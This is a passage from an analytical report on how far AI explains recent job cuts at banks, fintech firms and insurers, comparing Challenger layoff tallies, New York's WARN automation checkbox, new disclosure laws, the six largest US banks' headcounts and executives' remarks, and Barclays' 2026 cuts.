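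The AI category also includes every way AI can lead to a job cut. In the March report, Andy Challenger said that companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs", which describes cutting jobs to fund AI. He thought that AI was actually replacing roles in technology companies, where it can write code, and that other industries were still testing its limits. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, and at least some of its cuts are made in anticipation of AI. Some cuts in the category will have been made for other reasons and attributed to AI, since nobody at Challenger checks whether a stated reason is true. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count does not independently measure what drove each cut, and quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, who does not see mass replacement of workers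 in labour data.

### Banks, fintech firms and insurers in the tally

Challenger divides finance into three industries. "Financial" covers banks and other financial institutions, while insurers and financial technology (fintech) firms each have their own category. The table compares the first eight months of each year.

| Industry | January–August 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
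| Financial | 44,986 | 22,912 | −49% |
| FinTech | 1,813 | 7,347 | +305% |
| Insurance | 3,623 | 6,985 | +93% |
| All three | 50,422 | 37,244 | −26% |
| All industries | 892,362 | 529,914 | −41% |

Banks and other financial institutions announced about half as many job cuts in 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Much of the drop comes from August 2025, when they announced 18,092. Without August in either year, the drop is 31%. By the end of November, the financial industry was still not among the nine that had announced more cuts than a year earlier.

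American banks announced fewer cuts in the year when their executives were talking more about AI. This is evidence against an AI-driven wave of bank layoffs, but it does not rule out a large effect. Banks can shrink through attrition without announcing anything, and Challenger counts a multi-year plan in the month the bank announces it. In January 2024, Citigroup set out a plan to cut 20,000 jobs, so people who lose their jobs under that plan in 2026 should not appear in the 2026 figures.

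Fintech firms had announced 15,034 cuts by the end of November, up 254% from roughly 4,250. The percentage is large partly because the starting number was small. About half of the 2026 total came after August. The total also appears to leave out the best-known case, Block's 4,000 cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026) lists just 110 fintech cuts for February, the month Block announced its cuts. CFO Dive (2026) named Block among the technology firms behind that month's figures, which suggests that Challenger classes it as a technology company. Counting Block as fintech would raise the category's total by about a quarter.

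Insurers had announced 13,921 cuts by the end of November, up 133% from the same period the previous year. They announced 5,711 of these in November, the most in any month on record and slightly above the 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Announced cuts were already up 54% through October.

Challenger does not publish AI attributions by industry. Its tables list cuts by industry and by reason separately, though its staff sometimes comment on AI's role in a particular industry. According to the May report, employers cited AI for "the bulk" of that month's 5,731 fintech cuts. For banks, Challenger has offered only a March comment from Andy Challenger that AI was affecting financial institutions, which were also carrying out traditional cost-cutting while markets were volatile.

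If "the bulk" means more than half, then fintech firms attributed at least 2,900 cuts to AI in May, about 8% of the 37,244 cuts across finance by August. Based on the published figures, the share of finance cuts that employers attributed to AI could therefore be anywhere from about 8% to 100%. Even at 100%, finance would account for less than a third of all the cuts that employers attributed to AI in those months, so most of the national figure that journalists quote in stories about banks must come from other industries.

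### New York's checkbox

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul directed New York's Department of Labor to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. In March the department added a checkbox for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that mark it must name the technology.

More than 160 companies had filed notices by early 2026, and none had chosen that reason, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*. They included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Amazon, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI tools. The count was still zero in May, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), which lists the reasons employers did give, such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy and relocation. Giella also reported in December that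 no notice had cited AI, but only for the year after the change. A notice filed since May could have cited AI.

If employers answered truthfully, a count of zero out of 160 suggests that technology contributed to the layoffs at fewer than about one company in 50. If it had contributed at 2% of these companies, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be 0.98 to the power of 160, or about 4%. The alternative is that technology contributed more often and employers did not admit it.

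New York's figure is much lower than Challenger's 21%, but it is a share of companies, while Challenger's is a share of jobs. If 2% of companies named AI and each cut 13 times as many jobs as the average for the rest, AI would account for 21% of the jobs. That is plausible because a single plan can involve more than 10,000 jobs. The two records therefore conflict less than they appear to, although New York's has no AI cases at all, even at firms as large as Amazon.

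### Why nobody ticked the box

AI may simply not have caused these layoffs, as Burleigh's experts mostly argued about the 2025 cuts at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

The filing rules also make notices more likely for layoffs that have little to do with AI. New York's law applies to private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state. They must file when they close a site and at least 25 people lose their jobs. For a layoff at a site that stays open, they must file if it affects at least 250 people, or at least 25 people who make up a third of the site's staff. A restaurant chain that closes a branch with 30 workers has to give notice, but a bank with 9,000 people in a Manhattan tower can lay off 240 of them without filing, as long as further rounds in the next 90 days do not bring the total to 250. If AI lets a bank remove a few people from each of many teams, the bank may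 never have to notify the state. This helps to explain why AI would be rare in the notices, but not why banks that did file left the box empty.

National Law Review suggests the wording confused employers. The legislature did not amend the WARN Act when the department added the question, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer it. They may also be unsure whether AI counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether it must be the only reason for the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the consultancy Guardian HR, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

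Confusion alone probably doesn't explain why no company ticked the box, though. "Technological innovation or automation" could cover almost any new software, so a few of the 160 companies should have read the phrase broadly and ticked it. Something else must have led nearly all of them to leave it blank.

Legal caution would lead employers to leave the box blank. An employer that ticks it has to name a product on a government form, which gives unions, journalists and lawyers for the dismissed staff something specific to challenge. No employer has faced consequences so far for leaving it blank. A company that credits AI when speaking to investors does not have to give the same explanation in a notice.

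Banks could also have honestly left the box empty. New York's notices cover only sites in the state, and large banks do much of their processing and customer service elsewhere. A bank cutting jobs in anticipation of AI has no technology to name yet, and one cutting jobs to fund AI has not automated the work. Goldman Sachs's warning to staff about AI was a forecast, and its notices may have concerned an earlier round of layoffs.

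For banks, I would put most weight on the last two explanations together, because caution and honest doubt both lead to an empty box.

 

No bank ticked the box, which is evidence against the claim that software had plainly taken over the work of a whole department at any of them. A bank in that position would have found the box easy to tick. The result is almost no help in judging the effect on smaller rounds of layoffs, attrition or hiring that never took place.

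### What newer disclosure rules would reveal

Governor Ned Lamont signed the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act in June 2026, and it took effect in October. Giella reports that employers issuing WARN notices must now assess whether the job cuts have a connection to AI or other technological change. A "connection" could be broad enough to include cuts made in anticipation of AI or to fund it.

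Connecticut matters to finance because many insurers have offices around Hartford, but it had less than 1% of the cuts that Challenger had counted by August. It also relies on the federal filing thresholds, which are higher than New York's. At a site that stays open, an employer must give notice if it lays off at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up a third of the staff. So an insurer could lay off 400 people from a large head office without answering the question.

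California's rule will cover far more jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Employers will have to disclose more information when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date. The state's Employment Development Department will have to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology and study AI's effect on hiring.

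California employers announced a fifth of the cuts Challenger counted in 2026, and Visa and PayPal are both based there. The state's filing threshold also suits the purpose better than New York's, because an employer with a large office must give notice when it lays off 50 people within 30 days, whatever share of its staff they are. But the new law leaves the thresholds and penalties unchanged, and applies when AI causes a layoff. A payments firm that cuts staff to pay for AI could argue that its budget caused the layoff, and one that cuts staff in anticipation of AI could argue that the AI did not exist yet.

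New York's legislature has passed a bill that goes much further. The AI Labor Information Act would apply to publicly traded corporations and to businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in the state. Each year they would report how many employees AI had displaced, how many hours of work it had removed, and how many jobs and hours it had added, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also report the positions they had chosen not to refill because of AI. The Department of Labor would publish the results by sector, region and business size. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by 27 August 2026, when its sponsors held an event urging her to do so, and Giella's December account of state rules does not mention it.

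This is the only one of the state measures that would cover attrition, so a bank that shrank without layoffs would have to report how many of the lost jobs were due to AI. To do that, it would have to estimate how many of the people who left it would have replaced without AI. Even Raymond and Dillon could not narrow down a similar estimate, and a bank's personnel department would have much less information. It could choose a low figure, and no one could prove it wrong. The report would also combine firms within a sector, so the public could not compare one bank's figure with what its chief executive had told investors.

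Another New York proposal, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would require employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice before AI or other automation eliminates jobs, and to identify the tasks and the supplier of the system, according to National Law Review. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place on a retraining programme. Employers that wilfully broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The rules would protect workers whose employers admit to automation, but would also give employers a strong reason to describe the same cuts as restructuring. The bill might therefore produce worse data than an annual report with no money at stake.

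Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile them into a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said the data would also cover changes in hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement.

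A national rule would close one gap in New York's notices, because a bank could not keep a cut out of the record by making it in another state. It could also link AI-attributed cuts to particular industries, which Challenger's tables do not do. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, so for now the best evidence on finance is what individual firms have said about their cuts and how their headcount changed afterwards.

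## The six largest US banks

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley publish their headcounts every quarter, and their executives discuss the results with analysts. This makes them the best cases in finance for comparing what managers say about AI with what happened to staffing. Together they employed 1.09 million people at the end of 2025.

### The headcount record

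The six banks had about 10,600 fewer employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, their largest fall since 2016, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). ThinkAdvisor (2026), which carried a longer version of the same story, puts the 2016 fall at roughly 22,000. The story attributes the cuts to earlier hiring rather than AI. Most of the banks hired heavily during the pandemic boom in corporate deals, then had to cut jobs when business slowed sharply from 2022.

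That explanation does not fit Wells Fargo, which did most of the cutting and has shrunk every quarter since mid-2020, including during the boom. Its headcount fell by 12,304 during 2025, from 217,502 to 205,198, according to its *4Q25 Quarterly Supplement*. That is more than the net fall at all six banks, because the other five together gained about 1,700 people.

The six banks shed more than 5,000 further jobs in the first quarter of 2026 while earning a record $47.3 billion. ThinkAdvisor's copy of the Bloomberg report lists cuts of 4,199 at Wells Fargo, 2,000 at Citigroup and 1,073 at Bank of America. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5,000 Jobs in Most Profitable Quarter* (2026) reports that headcount fell at four banks and rose at JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, so Goldman Sachs must have shrunk too. The three listed cuts total 7,272, so the two growing banks probably added around 2,000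 people or more.

Banks often settle their staffing in the first quarter, around the time bonuses are due, so the fairest comparison is with the same quarter of 2025. The six banks lost only 707 people then. Wells Fargo lost 2,135, so the other five together added about 1,400. A year later those five lost about 800. Wells Fargo's faster shrinkage accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two quarters, and the other banks' shift from growing to shrinking accounts for the rest.

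The record for the rest of 2026 is less complete. Wells Fargo had about 197,000 employees at the end of June, and its third-quarter headcount was 8% lower than a year earlier, which implies about 194,000. JPMorgan was still hiring bankers. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in July, attributes a 15% rise in the bank's costs partly to "growth in the number of front office employees". Citigroup kept cutting jobs through September.

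Weak business is a poor explanation for these job cuts. Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026) reports that Citigroup's net income rose 40% in the third quarter and that Goldman Sachs had its second-highest quarterly revenue ever. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo missed analysts' revenue forecasts, but their revenue may still have grown.

### Did the banks cut 5,000 jobs or 15,000?

In mid-April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the six banks had cut more than 5,000 jobs and that no executive had linked the cuts to AI. The following week the New York Times reported that the same banks had shed 15,000 employees and that all of them credited AI to some degree. The Miami Herald reprint puts the 15,000 figure next to the banks' first-quarter profits, so a reader would naturally assume both numbers cover the same three months.

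The two job figures agree if the larger one covers a year. The banks lost 10,600 jobs during 2025. Taking away the 707 lost between January and March 2025 leaves the last nine months of that year, and adding the first quarter of 2026 makes twelve months:

10,600 − 707 + 5,000 = 14,893

The last quarter's fall was somewhat more than 5,000, so the total comes to about 15,000. The Times figure therefore appears to cover the period from the end of March 2025 to the end of March 2026.

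Wells Fargo's own numbers support this. Its headcount fell from 215,367 at the end of March 2025 to 200,999 a year later, a drop of 14,368, which is nearly all of the 15,000. The six banks could not plausibly have lost 15,000 people in one quarter. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America lost 7,272 that quarter and two banks grew, so Goldman Sachs, which had 48,300 employees the previous September, would have had to lose at least 7,700.

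Over those twelve months, the other five banks lost between 500 and 1,000 jobs net out of roughly 885,000, or about one in a thousand at most. Wells Fargo accounted for nearly all of the 15,000 jobs lost, and its headcount began falling more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

Other outlets have also confused the periods over which jobs were lost. The Next Web stated that the six banks shed 15,000 employees in the first quarter of 2026. The Stack's *Wells Fargo slashing jobs by the thousands in AI push* says Wells Fargo had lost 15,000 employees "this year" by July, but the bank had lost about 8,000 since December and about 16,000 in twelve months. Fortune (2025) gave too long a period instead, writing that Bank of America had four fewer workers in the third quarter of 2025 than in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *BofA’s Four-Employee Decline Suggests Bankers’ Jobs Safe So Far*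 (2025), the decline was from the previous quarter, although headcount was also roughly unchanged from a year earlier.

### Did the executives credit AI?

The other half of the dispute turns on what the executives said, and here the two reports partly conflict.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told analysts that shedding 1,000 jobs by "eliminating work and applying technology" had helped profits, and the Times reports that he repeatedly specified that the technology was AI. Bloomberg quoted him on AI's "real benefits" from the same call but did not treat his remarks as linking AI to the job cuts. The Times has the better case, because it is hard to read his remarks as anything other than such a link.

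Of the two outlets' accounts of the other banks, Bloomberg's is closer to what the executives were quoted as saying. Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo credited the bank's continuing "efficiency initiatives" with 23 consecutive quarters of falling headcount, and mentioned AI as something the bank was spending more on, along with other technology and advertising. The Citigroup executive who spoke of a "productivity and efficiency journey" did not name AI in that phrase. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said AI could remake processes and "create more capacity to invest in growth", which is a claim about what the technology can do.

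The Times wrote that the banks credited AI "to some degree" with helping to "cut jobs and automate work". A bank that says it has automated some paperwork fits the second half of that description, even if it hasn't mentioned job cuts. That is probably why the list included JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, which were adding staff at the time.

The table sets out the claims and the main alternative explanation at each bank.

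| Bank | Change in staff | What executives said about AI and jobs | Evidence offered | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | −12,304 in 2025; −4,199 in Q1 2026 | December 2025: AI is "extremely significant" for efficiency and potentially for headcount | Software drafts credit memos and answers calls; no count of jobs | Cost programme running since 2020 |
| Citigroup | −2,000 in Q1 2026 | April 2026: cuts belong to a "productivity and efficiency journey" | More than 80% of staff use AI tools | Plan of January 2024 to cut 20,000 jobs |
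| Bank of America | −1,073 in Q1 2026 | April 2026: 1,000 jobs went through "eliminating work and applying technology" | General statement that AI brings benefits | Ordinary control of hiring |
| JPMorgan Chase | About +2,000 in Q3 2025; up again in Q1 2026 | Letter for 2025: fewer staff likely in certain jobs, but this is not the goal | None for job cuts | Not applicable while headcount grows |
| Goldman Sachs | About +1,800 in the year to September 2025; down in Q1 2026 | October 2025: a "limited reduction in roles" as the bank uses AI's opportunities | A forecast of savings | Regular removal of weaker performers |
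| Morgan Stanley | About 2,500 cut after record revenue; headcount up in Q1 2026 | By April 2026: will not replace jobs with AI | None needed | Moving posts between businesses |

### Wells Fargo

American Banker's *Bank jobs hit lowest level since prior to pandemic* quotes Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, telling analysts in October 2025 that headcount had fallen from a peak of about 276,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to about 211,000. He said the fall came from "real improvement in our efficiency", not from selling businesses or outsourcing. Large language models can have had little to do with the early part of that decline, because banks had barely started using them at the time.

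A long decline does not rule out AI as a cause of the recent cuts, though, because a bank can start cutting costs without AI and later use AI to continue. If that happened, the pace of the cuts might have changed. Wells Fargo's quarterly headcounts would show such a change.

| End of quarter | Headcount | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 217,502 | |
| March 2025 | 215,367 | −2,135 |
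| June 2025 | 212,804 | −2,563 |
| September 2025 | 210,821 | −1,983 |
| December 2025 | 205,198 | −5,623 |
| March 2026 | 200,999 | −4,199 |
| June 2026 | about 197,000 | about −4,000 |

Wells Fargo lost an average of about 2,200 people a quarter in the first nine months of 2025 and about 4,600 a quarter in the next nine months. The average from mid-2020 to September 2025 was about 3,100 a quarter.

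The bank lost about 13,800 people between October 2025 and June 2026. At its long-run average pace it would have lost about 9,300, so some 4,500 departures need a further explanation. Measured against the slower pace of early 2025, the number is about 7,100. AI might account for all of these departures or none of them. It might also account for more, if the old programme was running out of easy savings and would have slowed further without new tools.

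Scharf's comments suggest that AI did not have a large effect at first. Retail Banker International quotes him saying at a conference before the end of 2025 that "even pre-artificial intelligence" the bank expected to have fewer people the next year, and that it would probably book more severance in the fourth quarter. The jump in the fourth quarter of 2025 therefore came at least partly from job cuts the bank had planned and budgeted for without counting on AI.

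Branch closures explain little of the fall of nearly 16,000 jobs at Wells Fargo. The bank had 4,079 branches in June 2026, 56 fewer than a year before, according to its *2Q26 Financial Results* (2026). Even if each closed branch had employed ten people, that would account for 560 of the jobs.

Wells Fargo's accounts are also consistent with this being a funding cut. The bank's total operating costs barely changed in 2025, rising from $54.6 billion to $54.8 billion, although it had 6% fewer staff at the end of the year. Spending on technology, telecommunications and equipment rose by $620 million, or 14%. The bank spent about $170,000 per employee. If the people who left had cost only half that much, their departure would eventually save about $1 billion a year, enough to pay for the extra technology.

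That is what job cuts made to fund technology would look like, but the accounts do not link the two amounts. The technology line includes phones, computers and ordinary software as well as AI. Spending on staff also rose by about $550 million in 2025. It rose again in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of bonuses and other pay that rises with revenue. The figures fit equally well with the bank cutting jobs and paying its remaining staff more.

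In October 2026, Scharf described something like a job cut made to fund other spending. McMurray's *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of* reports him saying that a bank that gave a call-centre worker's job to an AI agent could "spend the same amount of money somewhere else" and spread it more widely. The example was hypothetical, but a bank that did this would report fewer staff and unchanged costs, as Wells Fargo has.

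Wells Fargo's executives say that AI software writes memos on borrowers' creditworthiness, drafts the presentations that bankers use to win merger business, and answers or reroutes calls from credit card customers. According to the Times, the bank has not specified how many of its cuts resulted from AI. In its July presentation to investors, the bank attributed the 7% fall in headcount over the year to "efficiency initiatives", the same phrase Scharf used in April.

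### Citigroup

Citigroup announced in January 2024 that it would cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026. The plan followed a reorganisation that chief executive Jane Fraser had begun the previous autumn to remove layers of management, and the bank did not present the cuts as an AI programme. Spread evenly over three years, they come to about 1,700 jobs a quarter. Citigroup lost 2,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, which is close to that schedule, so it would probably have lost most of them even without AI tools.

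Even so, the later cuts fell on work that AI could plausibly do. Butcher (2026), in *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought*, reports three rounds of layoffs in New York by September, affecting 820 people, and further layoffs of mostly middle and back office staff in places such as Tampa, Florida, and Florence, Kentucky. Her sources thought the latest round included teams working on regulatory reporting, compliance, fraud detection and "know your customer" checks, which verify clients' identities. The Times had reported in April that Citigroup was paying for software from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for tasks that included reading legal documents, approving account openings and organising customer data.

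Approving an account opening involves checking the customer's identity, so this is the closest match at any of the six banks between a tool in use and the teams that lost staff. It fits what David Parsons, an employment lawyer at Mishcon de Reya, told Bloomberg, that the "middle office is vulnerable" to this wave of automation, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026).

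The end of a regulatory repair programme could also explain Citigroup's cuts in the same teams. In 2020, US regulators ordered the bank to fix its risk controls and data, and it put many people to work on that. As the repairs finish, it needs fewer people in risk, compliance and regulatory reporting, with or without AI. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know whether identity checks per remaining employee went up, and how much of the departed staff's work was part of the repair programme.

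Fraser has offered evidence that staff use the tools. In April she said that the bank's 10,000 engineers had used AI to remap three decades of computer code in two days, and executives said that trading teams were saving about 1,700 hours a month, roughly the working time of eleven people. The bank lost 2,000 people that quarter. The trading example explains very few of those cuts, though savings elsewhere in the bank may be far larger.

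The Times also found that Citigroup's recent cuts included scores of employees from its "AI Champions and Accelerators" programme, whose members, on top of their normal jobs, encouraged colleagues to adopt AI. These employees may have been training their replacements, but any broad round of layoffs would include some members of a large enough programme. The Times doesn't give the programme's size, so it is unclear whether its members were more likely than others to lose their jobs.

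Citigroup's public explanation has remained general. A spokesperson told Butcher that the bank would "continue to reduce our headcount globally in 2026". In October, Butcher reported in *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts* that Citigroup had brought forward $500 million of spending on investment and severance into the second half of the year. The bank gave one figure for both, so outsiders cannot tell how much went on new systems and how much on severance.

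### Bank of America

Moynihan's message about AI and jobs changed within months. In a television interview around the end of 2025, he said he would tell employees "You don't have to worry" about AI replacing their work. In mid-January, according to Banking Dive, he told analysts that the bank's top cost priority was to "work the headcount through operational excellence and applications of new technologies, including AI". In April he credited AI with helping to remove 1,000 jobs and predicted that this would continue in the months and years to come.

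The statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Bank of America cut the jobs through attrition, by not replacing people who chose to leave, so current employees may have nothing to worry about. But most listeners would have taken "it's not a threat to their jobs" to mean that the number of jobs was safe, and within weeks Moynihan told investors he meant to reduce that number.

His April claim is the most specific by any of the six chief executives because it ties AI to a number. He also claims substitution, since "eliminating work" means that a person no longer needs to do it. But the reduction of 1,073 is only half of one percent of the bank's headcount, which had held at about 213,000 for two years. If 8% of staff leave in an ordinary year, a little over 4,000 leave each quarter, and the bank could have shrunk by 1,073 by not replacing one in four of them.

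Managers can leave posts empty for a quarter without any new technology, by asking the remaining staff to cover or by letting work wait, so a single quarter cannot confirm Moynihan's account. If AI had removed the work, the posts would stay empty while the bank served the same number of customers, but if managers had only delayed hiring, the bank would refill some of them. The bank's profit in the quarter rose by $1.6 billion from a year earlier, to $8.6 billion. Assuming each post costs $150,000 a year, 1,073 fewer jobs would save about $40 million a quarter, so they made very little difference to the results Moynihan was explaining.

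### JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

At the three other banks headcount has mostly been growing, which makes their talk of AI and job losses harder to interpret.

JPMorgan added a little more than 2,000 people in the third quarter of 2025, a rise of 0.7%. More than a third of them joined its corporate unit, which houses central functions that people expect AI to shrink. The bank's chief operating officer wrote in its 2025 shareholder letter that certain jobs would likely have fewer staff but that "the goal is not fewer headcount". The bank's filing for the second quarter of 2026 supports this for client-facing staff. Revenue rose 27% from a year earlier, and the bank hired more advisers and bankers.

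JPMorgan might have hired even more people without AI, but the bank's statements don't indicate how many, so the effect could be large or zero.

In October 2025, Goldman Sachs cited AI when it warned staff of job cuts and limits on hiring. *Goldman tells staff it will cut more jobs as AI saves costs* (Gillespie, 2025) reports that the bank planned to "constrain headcount growth through the end of the year". The cut was small and anticipatory, and the bank had about 1,800 more employees that September than a year earlier, despite several rounds of layoffs.

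A senior Goldman engineer told eFinancialCareers off the record that banks had not yet seen enough benefit from AI to replace people. "At the moment, banks have just halted incoming headcount instead," the engineer said. A technologist at another US bank also described a hiring freeze. The same article reports a rumour that Goldman will make rolling cuts in 2026 and has put weaker performers on an exit list. Investment banks have trimmed staff this way for decades. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but neither had an obvious reason to play AI down, and a hiring freeze would fit Goldman's headcount, which grew in 2025 and fell in early 2026.

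Morgan Stanley cut about 2,500 people after reporting record revenue. Its executives have said publicly that they will not replace jobs with AI, the clearest denial from any of the six banks. The head of its wealth management division compared a tool that will suggest investments for clients to JARVIS, the computer assistant in the *Iron Man* films. The bank's headcount still rose in the first quarter of 2026, so the cuts may have been part of a shift of jobs between businesses.

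Morgan Stanley's denial is about as reliable as a claim would be, because the bank has a strong reason to reassure the thousands of financial advisers it depends on. They could take their clients to a rival if they thought the bank meant to replace them. Morgan Stanley and Goldman both filed layoff notices in New York without ticking the box for automation. This agrees with what Morgan Stanley's executives say but fits poorly with Goldman's October message to staff.

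### What Dimon, Fraser and Scharf predict

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has said that AI will eliminate jobs and that people should stop sticking their heads in the sand, according to The Next Web. In the same article, Scharf dismisses people who deny that AI will shrink headcount as either ignorant or less than honest. News stories often print such predictions beside figures for past cuts, as if the predictions explained the cuts.

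Dimon and Scharf make milder claims about the past than about the future. Dimon's bank has been growing. Scharf attributed the first five years of Wells Fargo's decline in jobs to efficiency. By October 2025 he put the decline at 65,000 jobs, most of them lost before the bank could have used AI on any scale. He may well be right about both the past and the future. But if AI's effect on headcount lies mainly in the future, it cannot have caused most of the cuts that have already happened.

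Fraser has predicted less in public. In a January 2026 memo to staff, quoted by Banking Dive via Bloomberg, she wrote that the "bar is raised" and that she expected "the last vestiges of old, bad habits" to disappear. This reads as a demand for better performance. Citigroup expects to keep shrinking, and Fraser speaks enthusiastically about its engineers' use of AI, but in those remarks she did not say that AI would be the reason the bank shrinks.

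Wells Fargo's finance chief, Mike Santomassimo, told analysts in July 2026 that the bank "should be able to run" with fewer people than it had then. Its headcount fell again in the next quarter. The correct forecast is evidence that managers planned the cuts, but because managers control hiring, it would have come true with or without AI.

AI News suggests that banks will first keep headcount stable while output rises, then cut jobs once the gains are steady enough to plan around. Bank of America fits this fairly well, since its headcount was flat for two years and then fell slightly. Wells Fargo does not, because it was cutting jobs before it had the tools. JPMorgan has not reached the second phase and may not be following the sequence at all. The pattern is interesting, but it is a guess, because there are only six banks and many ways to fit them to two phases.

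Steven Alexopoulos, who covered banks as an analyst at TD until April 2026, expected AI to lead to job losses by a different route. Bank profits would surge at first, but customers would then use AI to find accounts that pay more interest and loans that cost less, which would squeeze banks' income and lead to mass layoffs and closures. If he is right, AI would cause the cuts without doing any of the departed employees' work, and the banks would announce them as a response to falling revenue. Investors seem to have started worrying about something similar. Xinhua reports that an index of bank shares fell more than 8% in the three months to mid-October 2026, and lists AI disruption, interest rates and geopolitics among the reasons.

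### How far to trust company statements

The headcounts are the most reliable part of the record. A bank counts its staff in much the same way each quarter and would face serious trouble for misstating the number to investors, so readers can use Wells Fargo's filings to resolve a disagreement between two news organisations. But the figures exclude contractors, so a bank that replaced employees with an outside supplier would appear to have shrunk. They also do not separate dismissals from retirements.

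Executives' explanations deserve less weight, especially when the speaker would lose little by being wrong. Moynihan's claim is specific enough that he would be embarrassed if Bank of America's later headcounts contradicted it. Scharf's remark that he expected fewer staff "even pre-artificial intelligence" is probably the most useful statement, because he was otherwise eager to talk about AI and had little to gain from saying it.

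None of the six banks has published the figures needed to tell whether software has replaced workers. Wells Fargo, which says software now answers customers in its call centres, could do so by giving the number of calls in each of two years, the share that software handled from start to finish, and the number of employees and contractors answering the rest. If calls held steady and staffing fell in proportion to the calls software took over, that would be good evidence of replacement. If the work had moved to a contractor, or customers were waiting longer on the line, the fall in headcount would have another explanation.

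## Barclays, Standard Chartered, insurers and payment firms

Barclays has published slightly more about its workload than the large US banks have. When it announced 5,000 job cuts in October 2026, it also gave a savings figure, a rough split by type of work and two measures of how its branches and call centres had changed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the payments firm Klarna have revealed more, because both had to go back on part of what they had said about AI.

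### What Barclays announced

Barclays removed about 1,000 jobs in the first half of 2026 and planned to remove another 4,000 by the end of December. In *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*, Mawson (2026) reports that the finance director, Anna Cross, told investors that around 60% of the restructuring actions related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the 60% as a share of jobs, which would mean about 3,000 support staff. If Cross was measuring the actions by cost, the number of support staff could be quite different.

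Cross also said that better technology for customers had cut call-centre volumes by 10% in a year and better technology inside the call centres had made staff more productive. She said changes to branch staffing had reduced employees per branch by about 10%, but she mentioned AI by name only when discussing the developers.

The chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, has given accounts of AI's role that are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 he said its "fundamental impact" was on the way but that he did not quite see it yet, according to *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (Norman, 2026). In October he called AI the icing and not the cake, and *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) quotes him as attributing the cuts to investments in technology "over a number of years". But Norman's November article quotes him as saying that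 AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains", which would make it the main factor. He may have been talking about one part of the bank. The icing remark deserves more weight because it comes from his prepared speech, in which he described AI as part of a wider overhaul of data, infrastructure and processes.

In May, Barclays' chief executive could not yet see a fundamental effect from AI. The bank cut the first 1,000 jobs in that same half-year, so AI probably caused few of those cuts. For the other 4,000, AI's effect may have arrived between May and the autumn, or the bank may have been following a plan that depended only partly on AI.

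Unite's complaint that Barclays used AI as an "excuse" assumes that the bank blamed AI for the cuts, but news headlines blamed AI more than the bank did. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) credits only AI in its headline and "AI and other technology" in its summary. The results document, as quoted in Prokerala's *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026), uses the broader phrase "technology-enabled". The AI label on a job cut can therefore come from a journalist as well as from the employer, and critics of AI washing should check which one supplied it.

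Unite does not oppose the technology, but its general secretary, Sharon Graham, wants employers to retrain staff so that they keep their jobs. According to Cameron, Barclays responded that it was putting £150 million into employees' skills by 2030. That is about £1,600 for each of its 93,000 staff, and less than a third of the roughly £500 million the bank expected to spend on restructuring in the second half of 2026.

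### What the savings figures imply

Barclays expects the 2026 programme to bring more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027. That is more than £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, which is too much to come from payroll alone. The bank's total costs, including buildings, computers and bonuses, are about £18.5 billion a year, or £199,000 per employee, and developers and call-centre staff cost much less than the average investment banker. If each departing employee cost £80,000 a year including pension and taxes, the job cuts would save £400 million. The other £700 million would have to come from elsewhere, such as suppliers, offices and old computer systems.

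The programme is therefore much wider than the job cuts, which supports Carsten Maple's view that it would be a mistake to attribute all of them to AI.

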